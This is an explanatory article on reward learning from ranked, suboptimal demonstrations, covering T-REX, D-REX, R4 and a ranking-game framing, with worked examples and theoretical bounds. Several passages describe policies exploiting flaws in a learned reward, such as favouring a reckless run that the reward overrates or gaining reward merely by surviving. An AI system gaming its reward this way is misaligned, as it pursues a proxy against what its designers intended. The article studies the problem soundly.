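# Learning rewards that exceed the demonstrator from ranked and suboptimal demonstrations

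## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator's level

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program on recorded examples of someone or something attempting a task. It suits tasks that people find easier to show than to specify, such as driving or household chores. The demonstrator's skill usually limits the program's, so mediocre examples tend to produce a mediocre program. Since about 2019, a small group of methods has aimed to exceed that limit by learning from differences in quality between examples. Explaining why those differences help requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward.

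Suppose a robot arm has to move dirty plates from a table into a dishwasher. The *state* is the situation at one instant, including where the plates are, how the arm's joints bend, and whether the gripper is closed. An *action* is a motor command. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The *reward* is a number attached to each state, say 1 when a plate lands in the rack and −3 when one breaks. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, so racking five plates and breaking another gives a return of 2, while racking four and breaking none gives 4. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Reinforcement learning takes a reward as given and searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

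Specifying the reward is often the hard part of teaching a robot a task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that it is unclear how to build a reward from a robot's sensor readings for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They warned that a simple approximation often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what people want. The robot can learn from demonstrations instead. For example, a person guides its arm by hand a few times, dropping a plate and swinging needlessly wide around a fruit bowl, while the robot records the trajectories, which are sequences of states and sometimes actions. The robot does not observe the true reward, which is what the person is trying to maximize.

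### Copying actions and inferring goals

The most direct way to use such recordings is behavioral cloning, which treats every recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. That objective doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so if the person swings wide around the fruit bowl every time, the robot will too. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect a cloned policy to do about as well as the demonstrator does on average, though it may do slightly better if the mistakes are roughly random. In that case, a policy that takes the most common action in each state leaves out the rare mistakes.

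Cloning can also perform worse than the demonstrator. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the problem as compounding error. A small slip takes the arm into a state that no demonstration covers, and because the policy has no training data there, the next slip is likely to be bigger. Cloning therefore tends to need a lot of data.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer the goal behind a demonstrator's actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as finding the reward function that observed, optimal behavior optimizes. A program can then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, including in states the demonstrator never visited. In principle, this could recover what a clumsy person meant to do. But standard IRL picks a reward under which the demonstrations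 look optimal or close to it, so if they include a pointless detour, the reward has to make the detour look sensible. Brown, Goo and colleagues call this a critical flaw of existing IRL in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), because a suboptimal demonstrator then leads to a suboptimal policy.

Ho and Ermon proved that a common version of IRL, which also favors randomness in the policy, can match the demonstrator's performance exactly. They work with the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted count of how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there. If the method can choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then reinforcement learning on the chosen reward yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A policy's expected return under any reward r is the sum of ρ(s,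 a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so equal occupancy means equal return under every reward, including the true one. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the demonstrator's behavior. With only a handful of recordings, the match is approximate, so the learner may do somewhat better or worse than the demonstrator.

An earlier algorithm has the same property for a narrower class of rewards. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or collisions, and gave a method whose policy performs close to the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008), pointed out that a policy that matches a bad expert's features therefore does almost as badly as the expert. They showed this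 in a small driving simulator with a driver who deliberately hit cars and left the road. That driver had 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second, and the policy produced by Abbeel and Ng's method had the same rates.

Three other methods recur in later experiments. Ho and Ermon's GAIL skips the separate reward-learning stage. It trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for pairs classified as the demonstrator's. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) also trains a policy against a classifier, but can recover a reward function that still works when the environment's dynamics change, according to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm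 that improves a policy through many small updates and limits how much each one can change it.

### The all-zero reward, and what a ranking adds

IRL has a second problem, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal. The extreme case is a reward of 0 in every state. Every policy then has a return of 0, so all policies are optimal, including both carefully clearing the table and throwing the plates on the floor. The all-zero reward meets the formal requirement of IRL but is useless. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed heuristics that break the tie in the demonstrator's favor by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

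A single strict ranking removes the all-zero reward without assuming that anyone performed well. Call the attempt with four racked plates and no breakage A, and the one with five racked and one broken B. If someone ranks A above B, the learned reward has to give A the larger sum, and 0 is not larger than 0. Brown and colleagues make this point for any pair of demonstrations that are not tied. A constant reward fails in the same way when the two recordings have equal length. (If the better one happens to run longer, a reward of 1 per time step passes the test, which is a real hazard in video games where good players survive longer.)

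One ranking is still weak evidence. A racked fewer plates than B, so a reward of −1 for every racked plate also puts A on top, with −4 against −5. A third attempt, C, racks one plate, breaks none and ranks last. The −1 reward would put C first, so the new ranking rules it out. If the reward depends only on the value x of racking a plate and the value y of breaking one, ranking A above B requires 4x > 5x + y, and ranking B above C requires 5x + y > x. Together, these inequalities imply that x is positive and y lies between −4x and −x.

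Every reward that fits the rankings scores racking five plates and breaking none above all three attempts, even though nobody demonstrated it. This extrapolation is easy in the toy case because there are only two features and both are the right ones. A neural network that reads camera images can satisfy the same three rankings in far more ways, and some of those will be wrong about behavior better than the best attempt.

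### Better than average, better than the best

Brown, Goo and Niekum define two ways a policy can be better than the demonstrator. It extrapolates beyond the demonstrator's performance if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations. It extrapolates beyond the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest return of any single demonstration. The three kitchen attempts have returns of 4, 2 and 1, so a policy that averages 3 exceeds the average (about 2.3) but not the best attempt (4). The distinction matters most when the demonstrator is erratic, since one lucky run can raise the highest return well above the average.

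Their 2019 experiments also roughly test how firmly the demonstrator's level limits ordinary imitation. They ran behavioral cloning and GAIL on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with a partly trained reinforcement-learning agent as the demonstrator. Each method fell short of the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks, though not the same six. On Beam Rider, GAIL scored 1,778, above the average demonstration (1,524) but below the best (2,216), so whether it beat the demonstrator depends on whether the standard is the average or the best demonstration.

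Cloning and GAIL each beat the best demonstration once. Cloning scored about 1,014 on Q*bert, with a standard deviation of 721, where the best demonstration scored 850. GAIL scored 2,700 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the best demonstration scored 1,168. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well both methods typically do. Still, the Hopper margin is too large to dismiss, so imitation strongly tends to stop at the demonstrator's level but doesn't always.

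### Turning preferences into a reward

A ranking breaks down into pairwise preferences, one for each pair of trajectories, so twelve ranked demonstrations yield 66 of them. To learn from such data a program needs a formula that links rewards to preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Writing G for the return of a trajectory, the model is:

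P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

With returns of 4 and 2, the probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or about 0.88. It depends only on the difference between the returns, so 104 and 102 also give 0.88, and equal returns give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward turns 4 and 2 into 8 and 4, which keeps the order the same but raises the probability to 0.98.

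The true returns aren't available during training, so the program replaces G with the sum of a neural network's outputs along each trajectory. It then adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The all-zero reward gives every recorded choice a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 per pair. A reward that assigns 4 to A and 2 to B has a penalty of 0.13, so training alone moves the network away from the all-zero reward.

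People also misjudge pairs that should be easy, but the plain formula gives such errors almost no probability when the gap in return is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the gap.

### Earlier ways past the ceiling

Several groups had already found ways around the demonstrator's limit, but each had a drawback. Syed and Schapire's method requires prior knowledge. It assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad, and doesn't know only the weights. The method sets up a game in which the apprentice picks a policy to maximize its advantage over the expert, while an opponent picks the weights that minimize it. The resulting worst-case advantage is never negative and is sometimes positive.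 In the driving simulator, the method learned from the same reckless driver and produced a policy with no collisions and no off-road events. From a fast driver who was indifferent to collisions, it learned to drive just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second instead of 1.1.

The improvement comes from knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. A designer who is unsure can enter each feature twice, once as it is and once negated, but Syed and Schapire show that this forces the guaranteed advantage to zero, so the method goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

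Other methods ask people to judge behavior instead of performing it. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Piot and colleagues) learns a reward from an expert's scores of whole trajectories, which any policy can produce. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) does this by linear regression of the scores on each trajectory's summed features. Its experiment on terrain navigation over a satellite image used trajectories from a policy that moved at random. Nine scored trajectories were enough to learn a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the optimum, and far better than random movement, even when noise shifted each score by up to 100 percent. However, a program computed the scores from the true reward and added noise, so the experiment does not show how well real people would score.

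Their main guarantee also covers only cases where the optimal policy's features are a weighted average of the scored trajectories' features. Because return is linear in the features, such a policy cannot have a higher return than the best scored trajectory. A more general bound applies outside this range, but it gets looser as the optimal policy's features get farther from it.

Some methods also learn from failures. Grollman and Billard (2011) used attempts that people had labeled as failed and sorted by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) trained a policy to match the features of successful demonstrations while avoiding those of failed ones. Preference-based IRL, developed by Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) and Wirth and colleagues (2016), needs only comparisons. But according to Brown and colleagues, the existing versions used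 rewards that were linear in hand-crafted features, and nobody had studied whether they extrapolate.

Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train deep neural networks. A person watches two clips of the agent's current behavior, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The program fits a reward to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model while the policy trains on that reward as it changes. Their experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations at the start of training in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). According to Brown and colleagues, the resulting agent often performed much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of queries, partly because one term in the training objective pushes the value of the demonstrator's actions above that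 of the alternatives.

Both systems need a person on hand throughout training. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the Bradley–Terry model but has someone rank a fixed set of demonstrations once, at the start. The policy then trains on the learned reward with no further feedback. This takes far less human effort, but it gives up the fresh comparisons during training that, in experiments by Christiano and colleagues, kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

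## How a reward is learned from ranked trajectories

T-REX first fits a reward to ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximize that reward. The first stage needs the recorded states but no actions and no access to the environment, so ranked videos of someone playing a game are enough. A person can rank the demonstrations by comparing them in pairs or grading them on a scale, because T-REX uses only their order.

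### The algorithm step by step

The input is a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Brown and colleagues used 12 per game on Atari, and between 9 and 40 on walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Comparing whole demonstrations would give a neural network very little training data, so the program cuts them into snippets. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes a snippet of equal length from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. A robot trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 snippets of 50 steps, so one pair of trajectories can supply about 900,000 pairs of snippets. Brown and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs for each robot task and 6,000 for most Atari games, where snippets were 50 to 100 observations long.

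The network reads each state in a snippet and outputs a predicted reward r(s). The sum of these outputs is the snippet's predicted return, R. If x is the snippet from the worse demonstration and y the one from the better, the program adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ log { exp(R(y)) / [exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))] }

The sum runs over all sampled pairs, and the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats x. If the network wrongly gives y a return 2 lower than x's, the penalty for that pair is 2.13.

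The ranking doesn't identify which moment made trajectory y better than x. Each training step pushes the predicted reward up for every state in y and down for every state in x, with equal force, so states that occur equally often in both cancel out. Over thousands of pairs, the learned reward comes to depend on whatever tends to distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones, which may or may not be what the demonstrator cared about.

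The loss also doesn't fix the scale of the rewards. Once the network orders every pair correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by multiplying all its outputs by a number greater than one. *RLAF* (2025), which trains a reward on preferences from an automaton instead of a person, avoids this with the penalty max(0, m − [R(y) − R(x)]), which drops to zero once the gap reaches a chosen margin m. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) keeps the logistic form and learns only from order, which lets it train on tasks with very different reward scales, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

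In the second stage, the program freezes the network and trains a policy with PPO, using the predicted reward at each step instead of the true one. On Atari, this took 50 million frames of play. *TROFI* (2025) ranks some of the trajectories in an existing dataset, fits a T-REX reward to them, and uses it to label every state in the dataset, so a policy can learn without new play.

### Why snippet labels are noisy

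A snippet inherits the rank of its whole demonstration, but good demonstrations contain bad stretches. Suppose one robot walks 6 meters and falls once, while another walks 2 meters and falls three times. If the program pairs the first robot's fall with a few clean steps by the second, it labels the fall as the better snippet. Brown and colleagues accepted such errors in exchange for far more training examples. This makes sense if better demonstrations have better snippets on average, because the correct labels then outweigh the wrong ones. It works badly when a snippet is too short to show what made the whole demonstration good.

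Atari games add another source of error because the screen changes as a game goes on. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, so a late snippet of a poor game can show fewer bricks than an early snippet of a good one. Labeling the early snippet as better would teach the network that intact bricks are good. The Atari version of T-REX therefore picks the snippet from the worse game first, then starts the snippet from the better game at the same time step or later.

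Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing both snippets at random. They suggested that this is because it avoids comparing a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

The rising reward is an assumption about the task and doesn't come from the ranking. If two games are equally long and the program draws start times uniformly from those the rule allows, the snippet from the worse game starts on average halfway through the range, and the snippet from the better game starts three-quarters of the way through. The network can then lower its loss by rewarding anything typical of late play, whether or not it reflects skill. This helps in Breakout, where late play usually means more bricks destroyed, but it could hurt in a game where a weak player can stall.

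### One ranking, several explanations

Even with perfect labels, a ranking may not determine the reward. Suppose a robot gives three demonstrations, and only the distance covered and the number of falls matter. The table scores these demonstrations and three new behaviors that a policy might produce during training under three rewards: 1 per unit of distance, −1 per fall, and the sum of the two.

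| Behavior | Distance | Falls | Reward distance | Penalize falls | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Middle demonstration | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Best demonstration | 6 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Long walk, one fall | 10 | 1 | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Careful walk | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reckless run | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

All three rewards rank the demonstrations correctly, but each scores a different new behavior highest. Rewarding distance favors the reckless run, penalizing falls favors the careful walk, and the mixture favors the long walk with one fall.

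The harm done by a wrong explanation of the rankings depends on the true reward. If the true reward is the mixture, a policy that learned only to avoid falls would still do better than the best demonstration, with a return of 6 against 5. A policy that learned only to cover distance would choose the reckless run, which has a true return of 0, below even the middle demonstration. Under the learned reward, that run would have a return of 20, more than three times that of any demonstration.

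The demonstrations can't determine which reward is correct because distance and falls change in lockstep. Each step up the ranking adds 2 units of distance and removes one fall. If the reward is a per unit of distance and b per fall, all three pairwise preferences reduce to the single condition 2a > b. Even a reward of 1 per unit of distance and 1 per fall meets this condition, with returns of 5, 6 and 7. More demonstrations that follow the same pattern would add pairs without ruling out any more rewards, so a ranking with many pairs can still reveal very little about the reward. A fourth demonstration with a distance of 8 and 4 falls would narrow the choice. Ranking it below the best of the other three would rule out rewarding distance alone.

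Where the ranking does not determine the choice, details of the training procedure do. Suppose a program learns a and b by gradient descent, starting from zero. Every comparison pushes the weights in the same direction, and they end up in the ratio of 2 per unit of distance to −1 per fall. The three new behaviors then have scores proportional to 19, 12 and 20, so the reckless run scores highest. If the same distances are recorded in units twice as long, the same procedure gives equal and opposite weights to distance and falls. The scores become proportional to 4, 3 and −10, and the long walk with one fall scores highest. Changing the unit of length therefore changes what the policy would do, even though the task and the ranking stay the same. In a neural network, the architecture and the starting weights have a similar influence, which is much harder to work out in advance.

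In a related result, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons that also record the strength of each preference determine the reward up to a constant factor on the compared trajectories. The result does not extend to other trajectories. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a fairly small number of comparisons can in principle be enough for all trajectories. The reward in the walking example is such a sum, but the example still fails, so the comparisons also have to vary the features separately.

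Better demonstrators don't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) constructed datasets in which a weighted average of the demonstrators' behavior is arbitrarily close to optimal. They proved that a T-REX-style ranking loss can still produce a reward under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the maximum by at least a fixed amount. Because the proof relies on specially constructed cases, it doesn't show how often this happens.

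### Prior knowledge in the T-REX experiments

Brown and colleagues made choices beyond the ranking that steered the network toward some explanations over others. The most visible was to mask parts of the Atari screen. The displayed score is the true reward, so a network given the score as input might simply learn to count its digits. They masked the score and the number of remaining lives in every game. They also masked the sector number and the number of remaining enemies in Beam Rider, the car's race position in Enduro, the rescued divers and oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero.

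These masks make the network learn from the gameplay itself, but someone has to know each game well enough to choose them. They can also remove useful information. With the oxygen meter hidden, the reward network for Seaquest has no direct input showing whether the submarine is about to run out of air.

On the MuJoCo robots, Brown and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward combined with the simulator's standard control penalty, which lowers the reward when the robot uses large forces at its joints and so discourages wild movement. They checked that the penalty by itself does not make a robot walk forward, so the learned reward was needed for that. The check doesn't show how well the learned reward would have worked without the penalty.

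The MuJoCo experiments also used an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random sample of snippet pairs. The policy's reward was the average of the five outputs, each divided by its standard deviation so that no network dominated through scale alone. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors. In the walking example, averaging networks that favor distance with networks that penalize falls would produce a mixture of the two, which is a safer guess than either extreme. But all five networks learn from the same demonstrations, and averaging does not remove any error they share.

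For Atari, the program passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This addresses the arbitrary scale of the learned reward, which can otherwise make PPO unstable, but it also changes what the policy maximizes. Suppose one two-step snippet has predicted rewards of 1 and 1, and another has 6 and −3. The network ranks the second snippet higher because its rewards sum to 3 rather than 2. After the sigmoid, the sums are about 1.46 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so the order reverses. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so a policy gains reward from each extra step it survives, even in states that the network rated as bad.

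In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained on rewards from short snippets scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories instead. They cut up to five frames from the start of each trajectory, then kept every nth frame, with n chosen at random from three to six. This makes a full race short enough to process and produces many slightly different copies of it. Because each example covers the whole race, its label is as accurate as the original ranking.

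This change also relied on the true reward, since the game's score showed that short snippets had failed. Someone using T-REX on a task with no score would have to notice the failure by watching the policy, and might not know which change to try. The start-time rule has the same weakness if Brown and colleagues chose it by comparing game scores.

### Ranking as a game between policy and reward

T-REX fixes its reward before the policy starts to learn, whereas GAIL updates its classifier throughout training but uses no rankings among imperfect attempts. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran et al., 2022) describes both as versions of a two-player game. One player picks a policy to maximize return under the current reward, and the other picks the reward to satisfy a list of pairwise rankings. If the list contains only "the current policy is no better than the expert", and the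 loss maximizes the gap between their returns, the game becomes GAIL or a closely related method. If the list contains only rankings of recorded trajectories and the loss is Bradley–Terry, the game becomes T-REX.

Sikchi and colleagues' own version uses both kinds of ranking with a simpler loss. For each pair, it trains the reward toward 0 on the states and actions of the worse behavior and toward a constant k on those of the better one:

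L = average of R(s, a)² over the worse behavior + average of (R(s, a) − k)² over the better behavior

With three ranked trajectories that share no states, the worst gets a target of 0 in both of its pairs and the best gets k. The middle one gets k in one pair and 0 in the other, so its reward settles at k/2. These fixed targets keep the rewards in a known range, which makes policy training easier. They also never exceed k, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss always decreases as the gap between the two rewards widens.

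Sikchi and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the final policy's true return can be from the expert's, in either direction. The limit shrinks to zero as the errors in fitting the reward and optimizing the policy shrink. A perfectly trained policy would therefore only match the expert, so the theorem does not support extrapolation. The reward also loses information as training succeeds, because when the policy visits the same states as the expert, the best-fitting reward is k/2 at all of them. This fits their observation that their method did not learn robust rewards that others could reuse.

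The rankings did help on hard tasks. Each method received recordings of an expert's states without the actions. The imitation methods that used only these recordings failed at opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen with a robot hand. Sikchi and colleagues' method solved both tasks after they added rankings of 10 trajectories, sampled from a reinforcement-learning agent's training data and ordered by true reward. T-REX did not get near the expert's performance. Here the expert recordings defined the goal, and the rankings guided the policy toward the expert's level.

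### Grades instead of a strict order

A ranking requires someone to place every demonstration relative to the others. Grades such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" are often easier to give, since a person can judge each attempt separately. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method for such ratings that they call R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. At each training step, the program draws one trajectory from each rating class, computes their predicted returns, and ranks them from 0 (lowest) to n − 1 (highest), where n is the number of classes. The loss compares these ranks with the ratings:

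L = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the network's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient to follow, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that vary smoothly. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

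Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward minimizes this loss exactly when it gives every trajectory a higher return than all trajectories in lower classes. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact or nearly so. An earlier method, rating-based RL (RbRL), lacks this guarantee. It pulls the predicted returns in each class toward the middle of a preset range, and this can exclude the true reward.

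The guarantee covers only the rated trajectories. If the three walking demonstrations are rated 0, 1 and 2, then a reward for distance, a penalty for falls and the mixture all have zero loss. R4 keeps every reward that fits the ratings, including those that would lead a policy to reproduce the reckless run.

In simulation, R4 usually did better than RbRL, though some of the statistical claims are stronger than the data support. Kharyal and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets for three robot tasks, with five runs each and ratings computed from the true reward. R4 had the higher average return on all three, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only on Reacher (−19.9 against −39.1), where a robot arm moves its tip to a target.

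They also tested R4 on six other tasks, using simulated feedback during training, against RbRL and three preference-based methods. They report that R4 had higher final returns than all four other methods on four tasks and learned faster on three. However, R4's advantage in area under the learning curve was significant by their own p-value threshold against all four methods on only one task, Humanoid-stand, where R4 averaged 537 and no other method exceeded about 30.

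A learned reward that agreed more closely with the true reward did not always go with a better policy. On Cheetah-run, the preference-based method PEBBLE learned a reward whose ordering of trajectories scored 0.88 for agreement with the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.60 for R4. But R4's policy had a final return of 748, and PEBBLE's had 464.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips of simulated robots. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. With these ratings, R4 achieved a higher average final return than RbRL, with 1,410 against 724 on Hopper and −27.7 against −44.6 on Reacher.

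These comparisons show that R4 makes better use of ratings than RbRL, but not that it exceeds the behavior people rated. The Hopper clips lasted at most 200 steps, while full episodes can last 1,000, so the clips' returns can't be compared with those of full episodes. The Reacher clips were full episodes, and R4's policies did worse than the average clip they learned from, which had a true return of −13.3. The best clip had a return of −2.9.

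## Mathematical results on when a learned reward can beat the demonstrator

A policy trained on a reward that fits every ranking can still perform worse than the demonstrations. In the paper that introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), Brown and colleagues gave a condition that rules this out. D-REX is a variant of T-REX that generates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy, but the condition, given in Theorem 1, applies to any learned reward, even one not learned from rankings.

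### A condition that guarantees improvement

The theorem describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. These can be hand-picked quantities or the activations in a neural network's last hidden layer. The learned reward is a weighted sum of them, R̂(s) = w · φ(s), and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is R*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), so ε(s) is the amount by which the learned reward is too low in state s. The remaining symbols are:

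- J(π|R*), the expected discounted return of a policy π under the true reward, and J(D|R*), the average return of the demonstrations
- π*, the policy with the highest true return, and π̂, the policy the learner ends up with
- Φ_π, the feature counts of π, meaning the expected discounted sum of each feature along its trajectories
- ε_Φ, the largest difference between π* and π̂ in any single feature count
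- ‖ε‖∞, the largest absolute value of ε(s) in any state
- γ, the discount factor

The learner's policy has a higher expected true return than the average demonstration if:

J(π*|R*) − J(D|R*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and the right side is the most the learner can fall short. If the left side is larger, the learner must be closer to the optimum than the demonstrator.

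The proof splits the learner's shortfall into two parts. The first is the difference in learned return between the two policies, w · (Φ_π* − Φ_π̂), which is at most ε_Φ because the weights are bounded. The second comes from errors in the learned reward. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by ‖ε‖∞ wherever π* goes and too high by the same amount wherever π̂ goes, which adds 2‖ε‖∞ to the shortfall at each step. The discount factors sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound's second term, 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

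Suppose γ is 0.99 and the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so no return can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the error term is 2. The learner is then certain to outperform any demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by more than 2 + ε_Φ. If the largest error is instead 0.5, the error term is 100, and the guarantee never applies because no demonstrator can fall short by more than 100. Guessing a reward of 0.5 in every state would achieve this accuracy without any data.

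The theorem concerns the average demonstration, but its proof works for any benchmark. A better demonstrator is closer to the optimum, so the reward has to be more accurate to guarantee an improvement. Suppose the optimum is 90, the average demonstration scores 75 and the best scores 88. With a worst error of 0.05 and ε_Φ at zero, the right side is 10. This guarantees beating the average, which is 15 below the optimum, but not the best, which is 2 below. Guaranteeing that would require a worst error below 0.01.

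### Why the condition is hard to meet

The worst-case error ranges over all states, including those that no demonstration visits. T-REX fits its network only to recorded states, so nothing in the training data limits the error elsewhere. A single badly misjudged state can void the guarantee, even if no sensible policy would visit it. The proof needs only the errors in states that π* and π̂ visit, but this helps little. A policy that does better than the demonstrations will usually have to visit states they didn't, and reinforcement learning steers it toward states where the learned reward is high, including those where it is high by mistake.

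The bound also counts some harmless errors. If the learned reward is 0.3 too low in every state, the bound's error term is 60 at γ = 0.99. In a task that never ends, however, this error shifts every policy's return by 30 and doesn't change which policy is best. An intermediate step of the proof uses the highest error minus the lowest, which is zero here, but the theorem replaces this with the looser 2‖ε‖∞.

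The other term, ε_Φ, is small only if the learner's feature counts are already close to those of the optimal policy, so assuming it is small means assuming much of what one would like to prove. Brown and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning can make it small once the reward is perfectly recovered, but a dozen rankings do not recover the reward perfectly. If the features lie between 0 and 1, ε_Φ can be as large as 100 in the example above.

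Splitting the shortfall the same way gives a version without this assumption. If π̂ is optimal under the learned reward, π* can't have a higher learned return, so w · (Φ_π* − Φ_π̂) is zero or negative and can be dropped. If π̂ isn't quite optimal, its shortfall in learned return replaces ε_Φ, and estimating that shortfall doesn't require the true reward. The reward error remains, so the result still depends on how accurate the learned reward is beyond the demonstrations.

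The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may beat the demonstrator even when the inequality fails. Checking the inequality also requires the true reward. Theorem 1 is therefore more useful for explaining how a learned reward can beat the demonstrator than as a test to run before training.

### What a ranking adds to an optimal demonstration

Two further results in the same paper explain why rankings should make the learned reward more accurate. Proposition 1 shows that an optimal demonstration can reveal little about the reward. Suppose a robot can put a plate in the rack, leave it on the table or throw it on the floor, and an expert always uses the rack. A reward of 1 for the rack and 0 for the other two fully explains the expert's choice, but it treats the table and the floor as equally bad. If the dishwasher door jams, a robot with this reward has no reason to choose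 the table over the floor. A reward that fits a ranking of rack first, table second and floor last must score the table above the floor.

Proposition 1 establishes only that such cases exist, and a three-action example like this one proves it. The ranking also determines the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them, so rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 would satisfy it even if a broken plate is a disaster. The expert in the example is already optimal and can't be beaten, so the benefit is better behavior when circumstances change.

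Proposition 2 states that a total ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only which policy is optimal. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison between two policies restricts the weight vector w to one side of a plane through the origin. Ambiguity is the volume of weight vectors of length at most 1 that satisfy every comparison. Knowing the optimal policy gives a comparison between it and each alternative, and a total ranking also gives the comparisons among the alternatives.

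Proposition 2 compares a complete ranking, with the optimal policy at the top, against the optimal policy alone, but a T-REX user has neither. In the walking example from the previous section, the three ranked demonstrations reduce to one condition on the two weights, which leaves exactly 50% of the possible rewards. If the true reward is the mixture of distance and falls, the long walk with one fall is the best of the six behaviors in the table. Knowing only that fact leaves about 13% of the possible rewards, while ranking all six behaviors leaves about 1.4%. In this example, the full ranking narrows the rewards more than the optimal demonstration does, as Proposition 2 requires, but the optimal demonstration narrows them much more than a ranking of three mediocre ones.

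### Do seven comparisons remove 99% of the ambiguity?

Corollary 1 puts a number on how fast comparisons narrow the choice. To remove x% of the ambiguity, it is enough to have k random comparisons, where:

k = log₂ [1 / (1 − x/100)]

Eliminating 99% of the wrong rewards gives k = 6.6, so seven comparisons suffice. Eliminating 99.9% takes ten. The formula follows from the claim that each comparison eliminates, on average, half of the remaining wrong rewards.

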